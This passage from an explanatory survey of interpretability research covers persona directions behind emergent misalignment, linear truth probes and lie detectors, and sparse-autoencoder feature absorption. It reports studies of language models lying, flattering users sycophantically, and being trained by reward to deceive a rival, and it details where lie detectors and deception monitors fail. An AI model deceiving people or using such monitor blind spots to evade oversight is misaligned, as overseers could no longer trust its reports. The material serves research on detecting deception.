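If the persona account is right, who is speaking should matter even when the words stay the same. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5 identical responses after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. For each of four unrelated subjects, including code, the difference between the model's representations under the two prompts gave a small set of persona directions. These sets overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would. Nadaf then either removed the shared directions while fine-tuning the model on narrow bad data or added them to the original model.

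| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on narrow bad data | 27.7% |
| The same, with persona directions removed throughout | 0.0% |
| The same, with random directions removed throughout | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, with persona directions added | up to 45.4% |

The zero is weaker evidence for a persona than it looks, because the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour, and its score for that fell from 0.902 to 0. Removing the directions may have prevented it from learning to give any bad advice. The last row is stronger evidence, since the model became misaligned without any training on bad examples, and adding a random direction of the same size had no such effect. Removing the persona directions after fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, so they may not be its only cause.

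Other models have shown similar results. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning four open models strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Adding single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

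Nadaf's measurements of the first training step also give some support to a less specific explanation, that training happens to push many behaviours in the same direction. Training on insecure code moved the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than training on the teaching version did, but the difference was only about 7% of the movement the two had in common. A first step on ordinary, harmless chat moved the model at least as far in that direction, so much of the early movement had nothing to do with bad intent.

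The clearest evidence that simplicity matters comes from changing the training method but not the data. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's parameters, with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small number of added ones. Training on insecure code moved Qwen2.5 models towards the misaligned persona under low-rank adaptation, but away from it under full fine-tuning. This difference suggests that the outcome depends on more than the data and the model's existing categories. The paper's explanation is that using the persona is the simplest solution when few parameters can change, but that a model with more capacity to change can learn the coding behaviour separately. Openly harmful training data led to misalignment under both methods, so this explanation applies only to data whose harm is less obvious.

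Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong runs in which the model fitted the bad data equally well but stayed better aligned on other questions. One would expect this if the broad solution is easier to reach, but another method might still find a narrow one.

The experiments of 2026 therefore fit a combination of the three accounts better than any one alone. The model's existing representations affect which answers change, a persona can produce the change, and the training method affects whether the model uses that persona. But the studies used different models and training data, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as still contested. It also cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment can change substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the same answers, and that the usual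 measure doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. To address these problems, it pairs each harmful training set with a matched harmless one and reports coherence, capability and refusals alongside eight kinds of misaligned behaviour.

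## Testing whether a model has a concept with probes and interventions

Most claims that a model encodes a concept rest on probes, including the claims that Othello networks represent the board and that some image encoders keep details their language models don't use. But a probe can score well when the model lacks the concept, and badly when the model has it. Researchers have studied this problem most closely for the concept of truth, because a probe that could detect when a model represents its own statement as false would be a lie detector.

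### Fitting a linear probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes to separate true statements from false ones in Llama 3.1 8B. Their simplest experiment had four steps:

1. Choose labelled examples. The team used 1,594 statements about cities, half of them true, such as "The city of Paris is in France."
2. Run the model on each statement and record a representation h. The team took the 4,096 numbers at the last token, since only that position can draw on the whole statement.
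3. Fit the probe on 1,116 of the statements.
4. Test it on the other 478.

The probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Fitting adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. If h is (2, −1), w is (1.5, 0.5) and b is −1, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p is about 0.82. Poulis and colleagues subtracted the average representation from every h beforehand and left out b. Researchers call the direction of w in the space of representations a truth direction. The mass-mean probe, one of several that *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares, skips the fitting and uses the direction between the average representations of the true and the false statements.

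Only accuracy on the held-out statements counts as evidence, because a linear probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labelling of the 1,116 training statements, including a random one.

A concept activation vector, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a variant of the probe mostly used on images. To get one for "striped", researchers train a linear classifier to separate a layer's representations of striped pictures from those of other pictures, and keep its direction v. Then, for each picture in a class such as zebras, they calculate whether moving its representation slightly along v would raise the zebra logit. The concept's score for that class is the share of pictures for which it would.

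These vectors pick up coincidences in the data. Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, made several versions of a set of simple drawings, pairing red with triangles more often in each. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" became more alike, and the association raised the score of "red" for the class of striped triangles. The scores also depended on where in the picture the stripes appeared, so a vector labelled "striped" may stand for "striped on the left".

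### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examined this problem for probes that assign each word in a sentence one of 45 parts of speech. Because a representation usually reveals which word it came from, a flexible probe could memorise that "dog" is a noun even if the model doesn't represent nouns as a group.

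Their control task gives each distinct word a random tag and keeps it for every occurrence. "Dog" might always count as a past-tense verb and "the" as an adjective. A probe can only get these tags right by memorising them word by word, so its accuracy on them shows how much it can memorise:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives the results for ELMo, a language model from 2018. A hidden layer makes a probe nonlinear, and more units make it more flexible.

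| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags. But the one with 1,000 units does almost as well on random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but its selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that it makes individual words easier to recognise.

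*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control, so the best possible model of the control just memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity ranked a probe last but other evidence contradicted that ranking. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring how short a message could convey the labels to someone who already has the representations. If a representation encodes a property clearly, a short message is enough.

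Random labels can test whether a probe is memorising, but not whether it is reading a rival concept. In the mushroom example, a probe that reads pine needles instead of white gills would score perfectly on gills and poorly on random labels, so it would be highly selective despite reading the wrong concept. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, which goes too far.

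### Testing whether the model uses the concept

A model can also encode a property that has no effect on its output. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare this to forecasting share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but he doesn't believe them or invest by them. Following Harding, they hold that a pattern of activity represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the pattern can misrepresent the property.

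Researchers test for use by changing the representation while the model runs. One method is to erase the probe's direction. If u is that direction, scaled to length 1, then

h′ = h − (h · u) u

Erasing the direction u = (1, 0) from h = (3, 4) gives (0, 4). If the model's answers change after the erasure, something along that direction affected them. If they don't, the model may hold the same information in other directions. Iterative nullspace projection therefore erases one direction, trains a new probe on what remains, erases that probe's direction, and repeats. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to Llama 3.3 70B and found five directions at right angles to one another, each of which separated true from false well across all the paper's datasets. Erasing only one would leave the other four for the model to use.

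The opposite method adds a direction, h′ = h + αd, where α sets the strength. Nanda and colleagues used it to turn "your" disc into "my" disc in Othello. It shows that the direction can change the output, but a large α may create representations that never occur in ordinary use. Adding a random direction of the same size helps to show whether any change of that size would have had the same effect.

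Swapping activations avoids some of this artificiality because the inserted numbers come from a real run. Suppose a model judges "The city of Paris is in France" true and "The city of Paris is in Spain" false. A researcher copies the representation at one position from the first run into the second. If the model now answers "true", the copied numbers contain something the model uses to answer. But they also contain everything else that distinguishes France from Spain, so a better test copies only the part along the probe's direction. Poulis and colleagues report that earlier work by Marks and Tegmark used swaps to choose which layer to probe for truth.

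Probes and interventions can also be used together. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would succeed when transplanted into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position. To control for this, the researchers also trained probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The original probes' AUC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model, so position alone did not explain their performance.

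### When a probe finds nothing

A probe may fail because it was trained on the wrong layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, Poulis and colleagues could read the truth of simple statements about cities almost perfectly from early layers, but the truth of sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" only from much later ones. The probe for these sums had an AUC of about 0.65 at layer 12 of 32, but separated right from wrong sums well at layer 25.

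The model may also encode the concept in a way that no linear probe can read. Suppose two numbers in the representation record whether a mushroom has a red cap and whether it has white gills, each as 0 or 1, and the mushroom is poisonous if exactly one of these is true. A linear probe with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b would need w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0 for the poisonous combinations, so w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. For the safe ones it would need b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, so w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, which contradicts the first result. A small neural network used as the probe can learn the rule easily, but then the probe, rather than the model, might be combining the two features.

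Too few examples can hide a concept as well, because a few dozen cases leave most of 4,096 weights poorly determined.

If none of these explanations applies, the model may not have worked out the answer. Poulis and colleagues' probes did much worse on sums with two or three operations than on sums with one. The team didn't analyse the model's own answers, so the poor scores could mean that the model can't do the sums or that it encodes the result in another form.

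### Finding the edges of a concept

A high score on typical cases doesn't show where the model places a concept's boundary, so researchers need cases close to that boundary. The two cases in a minimal pair differ only in the concept, such as two photographs of the same mushroom with the gills edited from white to dark. A near miss has the features that usually accompany the concept but not the concept itself, such as a dark-gilled mushroom among pine needles. Poulis and colleagues created near misses in their arithmetic examples by keeping each false answer within 10 of the right one.

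Some cases are neither true nor false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue that existing truth probes rest on flawed assumptions, and they replace the true-or-false probe with one that has more than two classes.

Probes are often tested on new topics, but this test is weak if the format stays the same. *Rift* (2026) trained a lie probe on a small Qwen model's answers about history, and the probe also scored a perfect 1.000 on geography and science. But every prompt for a lie began by proposing a fiction game, while the prompts for honest answers were short, direct questions. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the game. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a stricter design, training probes on lies requested by the system prompt and testing them on other kinds of lie.

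The most informative test compares the probe's errors with the predictions of rival concepts. For truth, Levinstein and Herrmann list rivals such as "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "true and contains no negation". Most ordinary statements get the same label under these rivals as under truth, so researchers have to find or build cases where the labels differ. If the probe detects a rival instead of truth, its AUC for truth on those cases should fall below 0.5, because it ranks false statements above true ones. An AUC near 0 is more informative than one near 0.5 because it shows that the probe is detecting something systematically.

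### Early truth probes and the word "not"

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's representations of them. They trained on five topics and tested on a sixth, with good results. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30B with one more set of statements, and their networks classified 69% to 97% of the statements correctly, depending on the topic and layer.

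They then inserted "not" into some of the statements about scientific facts. The table gives the percentage classified correctly, where guessing would score about 50%. For the last column, they added the original facts and negated statements about companies to the training data.

| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
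| Fourth from last | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Eighth from last | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |

A probe that ignored "not" would get only about 18% of the negated facts right. The probes scored between that and chance, so they had learned something that follows truth in plain statements but partly reverses when those statements are negated.

Later work traced some of this to the choice of layer. In 2024, Bürger and colleagues found that two directions together handle negation, one for truth in general and one that reverses when the statement contains "not". Poulis and colleagues showed that the balance between them changes with depth. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on plain statements about cities ranked their negated versions almost exactly backwards. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. But the choice of layer doesn't fully explain the earlier failure, because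 Levinstein and Herrmann used the last layers of their model, where the problem should have disappeared. They also used a different model, different statements and nonlinear probes, any of which could matter.

### Looking for truth without labels

Supervised probes need statements that people can label with confidence, which rules out many of the questions where a lie detector would be most useful. Contrast-consistent search, which *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced, needs no labels. It pairs each statement with its opposite and trains a probe to give them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimise

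(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the probabilities for a statement and its negation sum to 1, as they should. The second is small when either probability is near 0, which stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. The method was often more than 80% accurate, and slightly more accurate than the models' own answers.

But properties other than truth can also fit. If a probe gives 0.97 to every statement without "not" and 0.03 to every statement with it, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.0009, although the probe has learned nothing about truth. The original method subtracts each group's average representation and rescales, to make the word "not" harder to detect. Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method with this correction on simple statements and their negations, and it still failed in this way. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.968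 for plain statements and 0.035 for negated ones, and its accuracy was 55.2%.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that arbitrary features, not only knowledge, can satisfy the consistency condition. In their experiments, several unsupervised methods found whichever feature was most prominent in the representations. Better normalisation might hide the word "not", but the methods could then find another prominent feature instead. The researchers expect future unsupervised methods to face the same difficulty, for example in separating the model's knowledge from that of a character it is playing.

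### Truth, compliance and role-play

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this with characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, which answered each question once as a helpful assistant and once in character. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as an assistant. On this definition, a flat-earther's sincere answer is a lie, so a probe that follows the character's beliefs will fail the test even if it reads those beliefs perfectly.

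In the basic test, a probe can tell lies from honest answers by the system prompt alone. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the same character prompt. They then built three sets of questions in which a rival concept pointed the opposite way from truth:

- likelihood: earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, so the model finds the false answer more probable
- character's belief: the system prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, but doesn't ask the model to say it
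- compliance: the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and the right answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" while a wrong one appears as "[11]"

The table shows AUCs for five linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B. They differ mainly in their training data.

| Training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
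| True statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| The new probe's data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The four earlier probes look equally good in the first column but differ in the second. All four fail on compliance, where they rank a wrong answer in the brackets the user asked for above a correct answer in other brackets. Their training examples didn't distinguish being truthful from doing what the user asks. Only one earlier probe, outside these four, did well on compliance, and it ranked the answers backwards in other tests.

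To train the new probe, von Klinski and colleagues added questions with a system prompt instructing the model to answer falsely, so truth conflicts with both compliance and likelihood. Its perfect scores on those two tests are unsurprising after that training. Its score of 0.976 on the character test is better evidence, because its training data contained no characters. The researchers still expect it to fail on rival concepts they haven't thought of, and one result supports this. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three rival tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

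A perfect detector of false statements can also miss deception. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some open models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false.

Asking the model is a simple alternative to using a probe. Anthropic fine-tuned models to lie, then had them classify their own statements as truthful or not, which they did with an average AUC of 0.82. The best technique it tried, asking a version fine-tuned for honesty, reached 0.88.

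### A probe that seems to show hidden knowledge

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the labels used to train a truth probe can, by themselves, make it score far below chance when a model lies. Such a score is therefore not enough to conclude that the model has learned to conceal the truth. In a simple game, the prompt says whether a flag is 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to the rival on every test trial.

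A truth probe fitted only on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. With allies, the true value and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so the labels can't determine which one the probe detects. With rivals, the two are always opposite, so an AUC of 0.006 for the true value is an AUC of 0.994 for the answer the game calls for. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for truth on the same representations.

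The information was therefore still there. The probe fitted on both had about twice as much training data, including labelled lies, so separating the labels may not explain the whole improvement. The probe may also have read a copy of the value from the prompt, which would be little evidence of what the model believes or uses. Ambiguous labels don't always mislead a probe. In two other models that always gave rivals the same answer regardless of the flag, the probe fitted on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth.

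Refitting the probe can create a similar illusion. Jayabahu tested 14 instructions to deceive on Llama 3.1 8B, and fitted a new probe on allies for each. The AUCs on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which made it look as if some instructions had reversed the model's representation of truth. But a single probe, fitted once and used for all 14 instructions, scored between 0.875 and 1.000.

### One concept of truth or several

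Many probes trained on one kind of statement work well enough on others to suggest that a model has something like a general concept of truth. Ying and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. In Poulis and colleagues' study, a probe trained on one-step sums separated true from false statements about cities with an average AUC of 0.96, and 1.0 when the prompt asked the model to judge the statement.

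The probes failed on two other kinds of lie, with AUCs of about 0.55. In sycophantic lying, a model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. Some of these changes may not be lies, since the model could believe the user. In the other kind, prompts told the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement broke the instruction. Yet a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, which Ying and colleagues take as proof that general truth directions exist.

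Such a direction exists mathematically, but it may not correspond to a single concept in the model. Suppose the truth of ordinary statements changes only the first number in a representation, and honesty towards a user changes only the second. A probe along the direction (1, 1) would detect both, even though they have nothing in common. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general directions may be sums of more specific ones.

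Comparing the directions of separate probes seems like an obvious way to decide, but ordinary cosine similarity can mislead here too. Ying and colleagues weight the comparison by how much the representations actually vary:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) √(bᵀΣb))

Here a and b are the weights of two probes, and Σ is the covariance of the test data. Probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary similarity of −0.92, so they look like opposites. But if the probes' first input has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated, the second hardly affects either probe's output, and the weighted similarity is 0.995. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. Low ordinary similarity between two truth probes is therefore poor evidence that a model has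 separate concepts of truth.

Erasure gives more direct evidence of partial overlap. When Ying and colleagues removed everything a linear probe could use to judge one kind of truth, probes trained on the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own data and still transferred to some kinds but not others. This fits a model with several truth directions, some shared by most kinds of statement and some by only a few.

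Steering the model along each of these directions tests whether the model uses it. On 1,024 factual questions, the team compared the log-probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B gave to right and wrong answers. Moving along directions specific to one dataset increased the right answer's advantage by 0.05 on average, which raises its odds by about 5%. Moving along the general direction reduced the advantage by 0.07, which lowers the odds by about 7%. Both effects are small, and using only factual questions favours directions learned from factual statements, so this is weak evidence that the model uses several concepts.

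The number may also change with training. Probes for ordinary truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version. A truth probe validated before chat training could therefore miss more sycophantic lies afterwards.

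## Listing a model's concepts with sparse autoencoders

A probe can only detect a concept that someone has already named and labelled, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a dictionary for rewriting a model's representations, and researchers then work out what each entry, or latent, responds to. This can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for, such as the "toxic persona" that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o. But the dictionary also misses some of the model's concepts, and researchers can easily mistake these omissions for concepts the model lacks.

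### Building the dictionary

The method assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a model represents each concept as a direction, and that a representation is roughly the sum of the directions for the concepts present. If only a few concepts are present at a time, their directions can overlap slightly without much confusion, so a model can represent far more concepts than there are numbers in a representation. Researchers call this superposition, and it is why the dictionary needs so many entries.

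For a representation h, the autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each latent has two parts. Its row of the encoder, W_enc, determines when the latent activates and how strongly (fᵢ). Its column of the decoder, W_dec, is the direction it adds to the reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could spread every representation over thousands of latents, none of which would mean much alone. Top-k versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

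Researchers usually name a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. If those inputs are all in Arabic, they call it the "Arabic" latent. But the loss doesn't reward a latent for matching a human concept, and the top examples don't show which Arabic texts fail to activate it.

### The latent that missed "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured such misses using the task of naming a word's first letter, where the right answer is always known. They mainly used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, and public dictionaries for it with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the model's representations of words and picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. They then compared the probe and the latent on words that weren't used to train the probe.

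None of the dictionaries matched the probes. In the sparsest dictionaries, which have the fewest latents active at once, the letter latents were usually right when they activated but missed many words. In the least sparse ones, they found most of the words but also activated on many wrong ones.

One latent, number 6510, looked like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 is high only if a detector finds most of the right words and rarely responds to wrong ones. In a sample prompt, the latent activated on every S word except "short". That word instead activated latent 1085, which responds to variants of that single word, such as "SHORT".

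The direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth that of latent 6510. But latent 1085 activated about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 did on other S words, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. To test whether the model used this contribution, Chanin and colleagues set each latent to zero in turn and measured how much the score for the right letter fell relative to the other letters. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. After they removed the S direction from latent 1085, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect.

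The dictionary therefore held the information that "short" starts with S in the latent for "short", not in the general latent for words starting with S. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one.

### Why sparsity rewards the gap

The word "short" always starts with S. If "short" and "starts with S" each have their own latent, the autoencoder needs two active latents for this word. It can use just one by adding the S direction to the decoder direction for "short" and switching the S latent off for this word. The reconstruction is just as good, and the sparsity penalty is lower.

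Chanin and colleagues prove this for a simple case. Let p₁₁ be the share of inputs with both the general and the specific concept, and p₁₀ the share with only the general one. Let δ measure absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The average penalty from the two latents is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

If 5% of inputs contain both concepts and 20% contain only the general one, full absorption lowers the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25. (The proof lets the absorbing latent's decoder direction grow longer. If every direction must have length 1, the latent has to activate at √2 instead of 1, and the penalty becomes 0.27, which is still a saving.)

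They also trained small autoencoders on artificial data with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one concept could occur only together with a more general one, the general concept's latent stopped activating wherever the specific concept was present. Even when the specific concept appeared without the general one 5% of the time, the general concept's latent activated at only 0.67 instead of 1.00 on inputs with both. Top-k autoencoders have no sparsity penalty but showed the same pattern, because a latent that isn't needed for one concept can be used to improve the reconstruction elsewhere.

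### How common absorption is

To count cases of absorption in real models, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which all the main latents for the letter were silent. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent had the largest effect on the model's answer, by a clear margin, and its direction at least slightly resembled the probe's. The absorption rate is

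number of absorbed words / number of words the probe classifies correctly

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones and some trained for the study on small Llama and Qwen models. It presents the rates in graphs and gives no overall percentage. The rates were higher for larger and sparser dictionaries, but no setting of size or sparsity eliminated absorption. They also varied widely between letters and showed no clear pattern across layers.

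These rates are probably too low. The measure doesn't count cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent activates weakly instead of not at all. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma's 26, because by then the model has moved information about the first letter to another position in the text. But absorption may be unusually common with first letters, since every word has one and it never changes.

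If a latent fails to activate on an example of its concept, that is therefore not evidence that the model failed to represent the concept. Gemma can name the first letter of "short", and a probe can detect it, but someone watching only latent 6510 would conclude that the model had missed it. The same mistake could be more serious in safety monitoring. If a developer monitors a deception latent, and a narrower latent for flattery has absorbed part of its concept, the deception latent may not activate when the model flatters a user dishonestly.

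### Size, training data and chance

Larger dictionaries also divide concepts more finely. In one Gemma dictionary, one latent responded to words starting with a lower-case l and another to words starting with a capital L. Chanin and colleagues detected this splitting by giving a small probe one latent and then adding others. Adding the second latent raised the probe's F1 score by about 0.08 for L, while extra latents made almost no difference for N. This kind of splitting does little harm because both latents are easy to find.

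Losing the broad concept matters more. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) gives the example of a dictionary with separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation, although punctuation may be the category the model uses. A researcher who read the list would then think the model's concepts were narrower than they are.

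A dictionary can also list combinations as if they were separate concepts. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a hypothetical model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six entries would cover these, but a large dictionary might learn nine, one for each combination of colour and shape. At the extreme, a dictionary with one entry for every training example could reconstruct the data perfectly without explaining anything. Choosing a dictionary's size is therefore like choosing the number of clusters in k-means.

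The training data also affects which latents the autoencoder learns. In the formula for absorption, the saving is proportional to p₁₁, so the incentive to absorb S into "short" grows with how often "short" appears in the training text. A rare concept may also get no latent, because leaving it out barely increases the average reconstruction error.

For similar reasons, a good overall reconstruction doesn't guarantee a complete list. The dictionaries that Chanin and colleagues trained for Llama 3.2 1B explained between 74% and 89% of the variance in the model's representations. No latent accounted for the remaining 11% to 26%. Some of that remainder may be noise, but it could also include a missing concept, and a concept that appears in only a few texts would add very little to the unexplained variance.

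Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data with the same settings can learn different latents. Martin-Linares and Ling tried to find a stable core by training a sparse autoencoder on one layer of Gemma 2 2B seven times in succession. After each run, they selected the latents that contributed most to predicting the next token and started the next run with those latents' encoder directions frozen. Out of about 65,000 latents, 197 were in both of the last two selections. Because each run passed encoder directions to the next, this doesn't show that independent runs would find the same 197.

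### Detecting known concepts and discovering new ones

If researchers already have labels for a concept, a plain probe is usually the better detector. Martin-Linares and Ling report that on SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark for sparse autoencoders, probes trained directly on representations often matched or beat detectors built from latents. This is to be expected, because a probe's training rewards it for finding every S word, while an autoencoder's training can reward it for missing some. Martin-Linares and Ling add that larger dictionaries reconstruct representations better but often do no better on such tasks, or do worse.

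The case for sparse autoencoders is stronger when there are no labels. Absorption does less harm then, because a latent that responds to most examples of a concept is enough to alert a researcher that the model may have it. The researcher can then collect examples, including some that the latent missed, and train a probe on them. Martin-Linares and Ling regard finding concepts without labels as the method's clearest advantage. A sparse autoencoder still can't show that a model lacks a concept, since a missing latent may only mean that the dictionary was too small or the concept too rare in the training data.

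### Nested dictionaries and trees

The best-known repair is the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025. It trains several dictionaries inside one another and minimises the sum of their reconstruction errors:

Σₘ ‖h − ĥₘ‖²

Here ĥₘ is the reconstruction from only the first m latents. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is among the first thousand and the one for "short" comes later. The first thousand latents have to reconstruct "short" without its own latent, so switching off the S latent for that word increases the error. According to Martin-Linares and Ling, this design substantially reduced absorption and splitting in SAEBench's tests, but its latents are still often redundant and still vary between training runs.

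Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build the hierarchy in directly by assigning latents to parents and allowing a child to activate only when its parent does. In an ordinary dictionary, a latent for women's names might not activate on "Lily" because "Lily" has its own latent. This can't happen if the "Lily" latent is a child of the general one. On GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, Tree autoencoders had about as little absorption as Matryoshka ones, and both had less than a top-k version.

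Two latents can activate together without one's concept being part of the other's. For example, a latent for words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", was weakly active whenever a latent for political words such as "Republican" was. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the parent's direction to contribute to the child's concept, which they check with a probe. Tree autoencoders found many more parent–child pairs that met this standard than the alternatives did, although Cao and colleagues had designed the training to meet it. Tree autoencoders also contain more dead latents, which never activate.

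### Whether concepts are directions

All these designs assume that concepts are directions. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* distinguishes two versions of this assumption. Considerable evidence supports the weak version, that models represent many concepts as directions. The successes so far don't establish the strong version, that models represent all or nearly all concepts this way, because researchers looking for directions will mostly find the concepts that are represented as directions.

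The essay gives two kinds of counterexample. A model might count how often it has repeated some internal step. The count could have its own direction, but no set of example texts would reveal what that direction meant. A model might also follow a rule without representing it anywhere. For example, a collection of circuits could produce legal knight moves in chess without any direction for the rule. In that case, even a complete list of the model's directions would leave out some of what it knows.

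Geometry also limits which concepts latents can pick out. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) study this limit in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treating a concept as a set of inputs. In a standard autoencoder with ReLU, each latent activates on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a representation contains only a temperature, and the concept is "too cold or too hot". Any latent that activates at both −10 and 40 degrees must also activate at 15. Requiring several such latents to be active together doesn't help, because all of them are active at 15.

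The paper proves a general version of this, so a larger dictionary does not always solve the problem. The proof applies only to combinations that require every chosen latent to be active. If a combination required only at least one active latent, a latent for "too cold" and another for "too hot" would cover the concept, but a researcher would have to realise that the two belong together.

Some researchers who use sparse autoencoders are also looking for alternatives. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) first assume that concepts are directions and list 32,000 of them in the image encoder DINOv2. They then question that assumption and propose the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, a theory based on weighted averages.

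### What four image generators leave out

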